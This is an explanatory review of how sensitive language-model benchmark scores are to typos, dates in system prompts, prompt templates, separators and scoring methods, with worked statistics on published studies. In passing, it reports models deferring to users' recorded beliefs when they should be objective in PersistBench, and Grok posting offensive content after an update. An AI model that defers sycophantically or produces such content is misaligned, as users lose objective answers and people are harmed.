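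### Item difficulty and wording

In tests that Tran previews, replacing words with commonly confused ones hardly changed any model's accuracy on a set of science questions, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers. Romanou and colleagues capture this kind of instability with their variance decomposition, the split between question difficulty and wording mentioned earlier.

They record each result as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the share of wordings under which the model answers a particular question correctly. Then

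total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first term, item difficulty, is large when the model reliably answers some questions and reliably fails others. The second term is prompt sensitivity. For a single question, p(1 − p) is zero if the result is the same under every wording and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the wordings succeed. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

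Suppose a model answers four questions under four wordings each, and gets them right 4, 0, 2 and 3 times.

| Question | Correct answers | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The model is right 9 times out of 16, or 56.25% of the time, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The last column averages 0.109, which is the part due to wording. The other 0.137 is due to item difficulty. The brittleness score is 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

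The brittleness score is the share of total variance that comes from wording, so it can be high for a model that rarely fails. For example, a model might answer 96 of 100 questions correctly under all four wordings and the other four under three of the four wordings. It is right 99% of the time. Its total variance is only 0.0099, but 0.0075 of that comes from wording, so its brittleness score is 76%. A weaker model might answer 50 questions correctly every time, fail 30 every time, and answer 20 correctly under half the wordings. It has five times as many unstable questions, but its score is only 21% because its consistent failures add so much variance between questions.

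In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models. The share was lower for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though still above a quarter, and their total variance was also smaller. A smaller share of a smaller total suggests that wording affected these two models less in absolute terms.

Wording also accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing could have the same effect there. A model that guesses afresh whenever the wording changes has about the same chance of being right on every question, so nearly all of its variance counts as prompt sensitivity.

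Random variation between runs also inflates the score. The researchers ran each wording only once, so they treat their estimate as an upper bound. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a fuller design, with separate terms for the item, the wording and repeated runs. Even with repeated runs, the score would depend on the chosen perturbations, since harsher ones produce more flips.

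### Changes in ranking

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so a perturbation that lowers every model's score by five points may matter less to them than one that reverses the models' order. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation. A single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

That figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlation measures how much the order changed, with 1 meaning no change. In a list of six, swapping one neighbouring pair gives 0.94, and swapping three separate neighbouring pairs gives 0.83. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Most perturbations therefore caused a few local swaps, while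 line breaks and quotation marks rearranged the list more. Rerunning the original questions would probably have produced some of these swaps.

The ranking test left out the two commercial models, but their average scores shifted in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second to Qwen-32b on the clean questions. It ranked first by 0.4 points with typos, and fourth, behind all three Qwen models, with runs of extra spaces.

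Kostić and colleagues found MMLU rankings much more stable. They measured stability with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Tau was 0.98 after synonym substitution, so about 99% of pairs kept their order. Their 23 models ranged from 13% to 86% on the original questions, and a loss of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. Tau was lower on SQuAD and AMEGA, between 0.87 and 0.93. For example, GPT-4.1-nano fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD after synonym substitution.

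In a small test on legal questions in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), typos in every second, third or fourth word generally lowered the accuracy of three models, but by uneven amounts that might be enough to change their ranking. A lead of one or two points on a clean benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which model will do better on questions with typos.

### Combined changes

Real messages may contain several faults at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by pairs of perturbations. The second change usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs lowered it by up to about 45%. The order of the two changes also mattered. Tran's tool shows how this can happen, since capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

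The 45% figure comes from one fairly small model that is unusually sensitive to quotation marks, so it is a poor guide to frontier models. In a separate test with Llama3.3-70b and Qwen-32b, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose. Adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops, but adding more spaces or line breaks often made little difference.

### Room to reason

GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, and a model might cope better with a damaged prompt when it can reason through it. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Its accuracy fell by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%).

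Reasoning therefore reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15% (the paper prints 17%). The error rate still rose by almost the same proportion, 34% with reasoning and 35% without it. Reasoning made the model more accurate on both clean and damaged questions, but not much less sensitive to the damage.

The clean score of 92.00% is far above the 78.6% in the main experiment, partly because this analysis excluded questions where the researchers could not extract an answer from the model's reply. The same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main experiment. Failures to extract an answer may therefore have contributed to this loss, although the two analyses combine the benchmarks differently.

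Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4. Wrong-key typos in 10% of words lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and 14.7 with reasoning set to high. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively. The study tested each setting on only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the typos could change numbers in the questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A long chain of reasoning can carry an early misreading through to the answer, and the next section describes cases where it amplifies a small change.

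A strict limit on answer length can make a model look fragile. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting, at three levels of severity. Seven models had to answer in a single token. Random words lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7% to 60.3%. Polite words did not reliably help any model.

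When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, most of the effect disappeared. Random words now lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 79.4% to 77.7%, and GPT-5-nano's from 76.2% to 74.6%. Adding a word lowered a model's score by a statistically significant amount in 24 of 35 comparisons with one-token answers, but in only four with free answers.

The researchers also traced the internal activity of three small models. When the researchers added a word to a prompt, features whose activity varied a lot between prompts became more active, and steadier features became less active. They interpreted this as a shift of computation away from stable reasoning. But they had sorted the features into these two groups by how much their activity varied between those same prompts, so the selection itself explains some of the contrast. The experiment with free answers is more informative about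 ordinary use, where a model rarely has to reply in one token.

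## Changing a date or a sentence in the system prompt

Changing the date in a system prompt does not change the question a model has to answer, as typos and paraphrases do, so a different answer is harder to justify. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing only the date could move a model's accuracy by as much as 14 points, the gap between the best and worst days of a year on a small set of problems. Two ordinary days probably differ much less. Sentences that tell a model how to work can matter more, and one such sentence made a commercial coding product worse.

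### A year of dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open-weight models the same questions with every date from 1 January to 31 December 2024. In most of the tests, the system prompt contained only "Current date:" and the date. The researchers also used GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, to look for questions whose answers depend on the date, and it found none.

Three of the six datasets (MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge) were multiple-choice exams. For these, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave each option letter as its next token. The model wrote full answers for the other three, which were GSM8K's school mathematics problems, HumanEval's programming tasks and a set of translations. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst dates, beside its MMLU score with no date in the prompt.

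| Model | MMLU score, no date | Three exams (average) | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 2.88 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.4% | 2.22 | 7.58 | 5.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.4% | 2.22 | 8.33 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.0% | 2.14 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.7% | 2.11 | 6.06 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 82.6% | 1.85 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 78.1% | 1.75 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
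| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.8% | 3.46 | 12.88 | 7.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 4.03 | 14.42 | 6.71 |

The average difference was 2.5 points on the exams, 7.8 on GSM8K and 4.8 on HumanEval. The largest difference in translation was 2.84 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation.

Stronger models were not consistently more sensitive. GPT-OSS-120B has the highest MMLU score and the largest differences on the exams (including 6.06 points on GPQA), on GSM8K and in translation. But Qwen3-Next, less than a point behind it on MMLU, had the second-smallest difference on the exams. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that scale does not protect against the effect. Every model did vary, but in most of these families the larger model varied less, and in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen pairs it did so in all three columns.

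GPT-OSS-120B's exam results are also odd. With no date, it scored only 32.3% on GPQA, behind GPT-OSS-20B (43.9%) and the much smaller Qwen3 4B (45.0%). OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, but this setup made them answer immediately. GPT-OSS-120B's confidence in its GPQA answers also differed from its accuracy by an average of 54 points. The 6.06-point difference is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when it can reason first.

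### Small daily changes and a large yearly range

The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as a tester tries more dates, even if each date has only a small effect. Suppose that every date shifts a model's score by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then:

| Dates tested | Expected gap |
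|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1σ |
| 7 | 2.7σ |
| 30 | 4.1σ |
| 366 | 5.9σ |

Dividing a yearly gap by 5.9 gives an estimate of the standard deviation across dates. For GPT-OSS-120B, this is about 1.0 point on GPQA, where the yearly gap is 6.06 points, and about 2.4 points on GSM8K, where the gap is 14.42. Two dates picked at random would differ by an average of about 1.2 points on GPQA and 2.8 on GSM8K, about a fifth of the yearly gaps.

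The tests also seem to have been much smaller than the published datasets. The study's appendix lists 14,042 questions for MMLU, 1,319 for GSM8K and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge, but the GSM8K results don't match a test of 1,319 questions. The difference between two scores on the same test must be a whole number of questions divided by the size of the test. Llama 3.1 8B's two scores differ by 9.85 points, but 129 questions out of 1,319 would be 9.78 points and 130 would be 9.86. Thirteen questions out of 132 would be 9.85. Eight of the nine GSM8K differences fit a test of 132 questions, a tenth of the dataset, and the ninth (GPT-OSS-120B's) is very close to 19 questions out of 132.

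Most of the MMLU differences are also consistent with a test of 285 questions, five for each of the exam's 57 subjects, and most of the ARC-Challenge differences are consistent with about 298. The GPQA and HumanEval figures mostly match those tests' listed sizes of 198 and 164, which are already small.

On a test this small, a few questions that the model gets right on some dates and wrong on others can produce a large gap between the year's best and worst scores. GPT-OSS-120B's 6.06-point gap on GPQA is 12 questions. If the model had a 50% chance of getting each of 18 questions (9% of the test) right, independently for each question and date, the standard deviation would be about two questions, and the best and worst scores over 366 dates would typically be 12 questions apart.

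If answers flip independently, the variation in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS-120B's gap of 14.4 points would fall to about 4.6. The average gap on MMLU, 2.3 points, would fall to about 0.3 on the full exam. These estimates would be too low if some dates pushed many answers in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for such dates and found no sign of them. A date moved scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give, both for one model on two exams and for two models on the same exam.

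The normal distribution is only a rough guide. Llama 3.1 8B's measured standard deviation on MMLU was 0.78% of its average score, which is about 0.5 points, or one and a half questions. Its yearly gap of 2.11 points is about four times that, rather than the 5.9 times expected under a normal distribution, so dividing the gap by 5.9 would have understated its daily variation by about a third.

### What survives

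Changing the date changes some of a model's answers. Repeating a test with the same date produced identical output, so random variation between runs can't explain the exam results. Answers changed mainly on questions where the model was unsure. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen MMLU option an average probability of 84% when it chose the same option on every date, and 42% when its choice varied. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 99% and 77%. This would also explain why the average difference was 3.8 points on GPQA, which was hard for the models, and only 1.5 on ARC-Challenge, which was easy for most of them.

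The effect can change the order of closely matched models. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next came first when the prompt gave the date as 26 June 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B came first when it gave 27 June. Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. With no date, the top two models are 0.7 points apart, or two questions out of 285, which is too small a difference to rank them reliably. The next three are within 1.7 points of each other.

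No particular date consistently raised or lowered scores. Every model's exam score without a date fell between its best and worst scores with one, so deleting the date removes a source of variation but doesn't make the model more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend deleting the date where possible, or else using one fixed date and reporting it. Testers who reach a model through another company's servers may not be able to do either. Qwen3's own template inserts no date, but when the researchers used the model through OpenRouter, which offers access to many models, it could give the current date despite an empty system prompt.

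### Why longer answers varied more

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues expected step-by-step reasoning to make a model less sensitive to the date, since the model would rely on more than its immediate response. But when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through the MMLU questions, its accuracy varied more across dates than when it answered immediately. Adding five solved examples to the prompt had little effect on the models overall, lowering the average difference on the exams from 2.52 points to 2.27.

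Changing the date is more likely to alter a long answer than a short one, because every token is another point where the answer can diverge. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, a one-token exam answer would change 1% of the time, but 87% of 200-token solutions would diverge somewhere. Most of these changes would be harmless, such as starting with "To find the total" instead of "First, add the apples". Occasionally, though, a change early in the solution leads to a different method or an arithmetic mistake.

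Random sampling may add to this. For written answers, the researchers kept each model's default temperature and fixed the seed, a number that determines the random draws used to choose tokens. With the same date and seed, a model writes the same text every time. But a new date shifts the probabilities slightly, so the same draw can select a different token. Suppose a model begins with "First" whenever the draw is below that word's probability, and the draw is 0.50. If the probability is 0.51 with one date and 0.49 with another, the two answers start differently. The remaining draws then apply to different text, so the model has in effect given a second random answer to the same question.

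Changing the seed while keeping the date might therefore produce just as much variation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the date with several other sources of variation, but not with the seed, so the results don't show how much of the 14.42 points on GSM8K is due to the date. The exam results don't have this problem because they involved no random draws.

### GPT-5.1 and six other system prompts

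OpenAI adds the date to GPT-5.1's prompt on its own servers, so the researchers ran the model on seven consecutive days, from 3 to 9 December 2025, with an empty system prompt and reasoning turned off. Its GPQA score varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions. Based on the table above, a 4-point gap over seven days suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. That is higher than the estimate for GPT-OSS-120B, although seven days give only a rough figure.

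The researchers ran each exam twice a day, and the two scores matched every time, so randomness within a day is an unlikely cause. However, they did not control OpenAI's servers, and the company could have changed something else between days.

The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 8B the six system prompts mentioned earlier, without a date. The standard deviation of its MMLU accuracy was 0.78% of the average, the same as for dates. That implies a gap of about 1.3 points between the best and worst of the six prompts. Calling the model an expert seems to have affected its accuracy about as much as changing the day of the month.

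Other technical details had similar effects. The figure was 0.75% for shuffling the answer options and 0.61% for changing the batch size, the number of questions the computer processed at once. The researchers conclude that the date matters more than the batch size, but the difference is only a third of one question on a 285-question test.

### Removing or replacing the whole system prompt

A system prompt that explains the task should matter more than a date. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen et al., 2025) tested this with long conversations in which a simulated user keeps changing topics and requirements, such as the number of bullet points or the use of capital letters. Each conversation ends after three failures in a row. The "robustness" score is the share of turns in which the model meets every current requirement, averaged over conversations.

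The normal system prompt sets out what the task requires. When Jia and colleagues removed it for 50 conversations, Gemini-3-Pro's score fell from 61.5% to 52.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 46.3% to 43.3%, while Llama-4's rose from 35.7% to 37.5%. The strongest of the three models lost the most, in both absolute and relative terms. The researchers conclude that a system prompt is particularly useful to more capable models.

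The scoring magnifies Gemini's loss. Every conversation ends with three failures, so a 16-turn conversation can score at most 81% (13/16) and an 11-turn one at most 73% (8/11). Gemini's conversations shortened from 15.6 turns to 11.0 on average. Pooling all the turns gives a smaller drop, from 68.2% to 62.0%. The changes for DeepSeek and Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance. In the main experiment, DeepSeek's score differed by 3.9 points between a sample of 30 conversations (40.5%) and all 150 (44.4%), even though the prompt was the same.

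Removing instructions also changes the prompt's meaning. Losing the system prompt can reduce performance more in a model that follows it closely than in one that largely ignores it. Gemini's drop may therefore reflect good instruction-following.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use stored memories about a user, which many chatbots insert into the system prompt. A model fails if it brings up irrelevant memories or defers to the user's recorded beliefs when it should be objective. The main experiment used a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's. The researchers then replaced it with prompts in the style of Claude's and Gemini's, testing five models on 50 examples for each kind of failure.

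They found no systematic difference between the three prompts. Averaged over the five models, irrelevant memories affected the answers in 48% of examples with the ChatGPT-style prompt, 45% with the Gemini-style one and 49% with the Claude-style one. GPT-5.2 deferred to the user's beliefs in 58% of examples with each prompt.

Individual models did vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misused irrelevant memories in 38% of examples with the ChatGPT-style prompt and 50% with the Claude-style one. With 50 examples, a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance. The test can therefore rule out a large effect shared by all the models, but not a moderate effect on one of them. It is also a poor test of deference, because three of the five models failed on 96% to 100% of the deference examples whatever the prompt.

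Instructions about the memories had a clearer effect. Pulipaka and colleagues tested one prompt that told models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary and another that encouraged them to personalize every answer. The first reduced both kinds of failure but also made the models neglect useful memories. More carefully worded guidelines worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but three other models kept deferring to users at high rates. This suggests that a sentence about the behaviour under test can have a much larger effect than a change in the system prompt's general style, at least in models that follow it.

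### Edits to deployed products

In April 2026, Anthropic made its coding assistant, Claude Code, worse by telling it in the system prompt to be brief, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in its final response unless the task needed more detail.

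Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

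Performance probably dropped because the extra words had been helping the model. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. The drop was the same for the newer and older models, so this case is not evidence that stronger models are more sensitive. The new instruction also explains only some of the complaints. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a separate bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Both problems began before the new instruction and affected users at different times.

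The episode shows that a prompt edit can pass reasonable tests and still do harm. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and says it will introduce risky changes gradually. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic has since removed over 80% of the prompt for more advanced models. This seems to conflict with the idea that capable models depend more on their system prompts, but choosing which lines to cut is very different from deleting a whole prompt, as Jia and colleagues did.

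Instructions can also reach a product by mistake. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced a series of offensive posts on X, including the "MechaHitler" posts. According to the Grok team's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update had accidentally restored old instructions that affected how the bot interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. The team removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

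*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how reliably system prompts control a model's behaviour. It also notes that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can change them quickly. A user who notices that a product has become worse therefore usually can't check whether its system prompt has changed.

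## How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

A benchmark score depends on the model's answers and on the program that marks them. If a new prompt leads a model to give the same answer in a different form, a strict program may mark it wrong and lower the score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies arose this way. The paper has strong evidence for this when the instructions around a question change, but little when the question itself is reworded or contains typos. Its human checks also found many cases where the answer itself changed.

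### Three ways to mark one answer

Suppose a prompt asks a model which planet is closest to the Sun and gives the options A (Venus), B (Mercury), C (Earth) and D (Mars). The prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and the model writes "I have chosen option B." Two common scoring methods can mark this reply wrong, even though it is correct and follows the instructions.

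In log-likelihood scoring, the program gives the model the prompt, reads the probability of each option as the next piece of text, and records the most probable option as the answer, without using the model's reply. If the model is about to start its reply with "I", that word might have a probability of 98%, while A has 0.3% and B has 0.2%. The program would record A, even though such small probabilities are weak evidence of which option the model would choose in its reply.

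Rigid matching does use the reply, but it searches for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. It finds none here, so it marks the answer wrong. When the answer is a phrase, the program may count shared words instead. Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Fifty years" when the reference answer is "50 years". Only "years" matches, which is half the words in each, so the correct answer scores 0.5 out of 1 on F1, the usual measure of word overlap.

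In answer matching, a second model reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the two answers agree. If the correct option is B, "Fifty years", it should accept both "I have chosen option B" and "Fifty years". A model that grades another model's output is called a judge, and having a reference answer makes a large difference to how well it grades. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely several judges agreed with the true results on hard mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

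Marking errors can affect some users more than others. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script for marking answers to multilingual mathematics problems that treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German writers use the full stop to separate thousands, so the script would read a correct "2.000" (two thousand) as 2.

Scoring errors can lower a larger model's score more than a smaller one's. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open-weight models to finish with "Final answer:" and their answer, then compared scores from a pattern-matching program with those from a judge that had the reference answers. The judge agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the program scored Qwen3-4B 3.2 points lower than the judge did, and Qwen3-32B 23.8 points lower. On mathematics,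 the gap was 5.4 points for Llama-3 8B and 30.4 for Llama-3 70B, mostly because the program couldn't find the larger model's answer. All four Gemma-3 models lost almost nothing on multiple choice, so the errors depend on how a model writes its answers as well as its size. If a new prompt triggers these errors, a strong model can look less robust than it is.

### Twelve templates

Hua and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used GPT-4o to write twelve prompt templates for each benchmark by rewording the instructions around the question. Of the twelve multiple-choice templates, four label the options with numbers instead of letters, and five require a particular reply format.

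The researchers first scored the three multiple-choice benchmarks by log-likelihood, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) by word overlap, and MATH (competition problems) with a program that recognises equivalent expressions. They then scored all five again using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the reference answers. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they used only the Gemini judge.

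The largest change was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the school science exam. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The lowest score is exactly the chance floor, as we would expect if the program was reading meaningless probabilities under some templates. (The paper also gives a judged range of 17 points, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The intended figure is probably 1.7.)

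The researchers also ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Original scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
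| SimpleQA | none | none | 0.81 |

The first two columns of figures are the fair comparison, because log-likelihood scoring covered only the four open-weight models. Simply adding three stronger models raises the correlation, since nearly any template ranks them highest. On GPQA, the correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 with the judge, so their order still depended a good deal on the template. Results on MATH barely changed because its scoring program could already handle answers in different forms.

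The next table shows how much each model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied across the templates. GPT-4o-mini served as a second judge.

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, Gemini judge | Standard deviation, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6% | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 83.5% | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
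| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.54 | 0.37 |

These results show no sign that more accurate models vary more, at least in percentage points. The one large figure, for Gemini, falls to 0.50 with the other judge, so most of that variation probably came from the judge.

Two older models showed the same pattern. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral-7B. Much of the extreme sensitivity in early reports may therefore have come from the scoring too.

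### Stable scores and unstable answers

Although these totals were steady, Hua and colleagues found that many individual answers changed between right and wrong from one template to another. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The twelve answers to a question were either all right or all wrong for 88% of questions on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA.

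The researchers take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions flipped at least once, and on GPQA nearly half did. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the flips. Some of the flips on NarrativeQA may reflect inconsistent marking, since the students agreed with one another least on that benchmark. Twelve templates also give each question many chances to flip, so the rate between any two would be lower. Still, a person who asks a hard question once can get a wrong answer because of the wording, even if the model's average score is steady.

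### One character between examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from a smaller change. Many benchmarks put a few solved examples before each question. The researchers changed only the character that separates the examples, trying 30 options, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst separators.

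| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's summary gives 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but its full results contain a lower minimum. Su and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help. The results for the two Llama models support this only on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where the gap widened. The gap narrowed on the other two tests.

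GPT-4o was the strongest model in the study, which makes its result the most striking, but it is also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs, so the researchers had GPT-4o write its answers. The standard program failed to read them correctly, so the researchers replaced it with their own search pattern. That pattern matches a letter at the start of the reply or after a phrase such as "the correct answer is", and it doesn't seem to handle letters in bold type. No judge checked the replies, so some of the 45.6 points may be correct answers that the pattern missed.

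Two separators also account for most of the gap. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 separators. The question mark gave the worst result in six of the study's 13 model-benchmark combinations. It comes right after a solved example, so "Answer: B" becomes "Answer: B?", which may make the example look doubtful.

The open-weight models' scores are also suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 47.7% on ARC-Challenge with any separator, but averaged 82.6% under Hua and colleagues' judge. The prompts differ, but a gap that large suggests that the scoring substantially understated the model's ability.

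Some of the sensitivity probably comes from the model itself rather than the scoring. On a task where the model has to look up a word in a list of examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. By Su and colleagues' measure, the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, focused on the right entry 25% more strongly with line breaks than with spaces. Naming the separator in the prompt raised average scores, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, so users can reduce the problem by explaining their layout.

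### Formatting tests on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found that changes in prompt formatting affected larger models much less than smaller ones. It varied the formatting in the same ways as Sclar and colleagues, on tasks such as finding the longest word in a sentence. Over ten tasks, the gap between the best and worst formats averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt for the two large models included solved examples and an instruction in capitals to output only the answer, which made scoring errors unlikely.

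Formatting still mattered on some tasks, where the gap reached 8 to 10 points even for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer reduced the average gap to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

Log-likelihood scoring can show less sensitivity than scoring written answers. In the same study, Seleznyov and colleagues scored eight small models both by ranking the probabilities of the options and by exact matching of written answers. Every model varied more with written answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. The same model varied by 28 points under log-likelihood scoring in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

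The prompts probably explain the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples in the same format as the question, which showed that a bare answer should come next. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates had no examples, and several asked for a full sentence. Either scoring method can work if the model is about to write what the program checks for, but can fail badly otherwise.

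### Errors by the judge, and tidy templates

Judges are sensitive to wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the judging instructions. They measured each judge's disagreement between the two wordings and subtracted its disagreement with itself when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, and by 3.4 to 4.5 points when they chose the better of two texts.

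These judges had no reference answers, so the figures probably overstate the problem for answer matching. Hua and colleagues also kept the judging instructions fixed within each benchmark, so this kind of sensitivity could not create differences between their templates. A judge that accepted wrong answers could still hide real differences, but theirs agreed closely with the students (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

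Answer matching also needs questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two multiple-choice benchmarks and had to discard more than half of the questions, which were too vague or had several right answers. They didn't test whether a model could fool the judge by giving several answers at once.

A more important limit is that the twelve templates are much tidier than real messages. GPT-4o wrote them in correct English, and the question itself never changed. On SimpleQA, eleven of the twelve templates just add a sentence such as "Channel your inner detective" before the question. Hua and colleagues report similar results on ARC-Challenge with over 100 prompts, but those prompts are of the same kind, so they don't cover misspellings, dialect or missing details either.

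### Which reported drops remain

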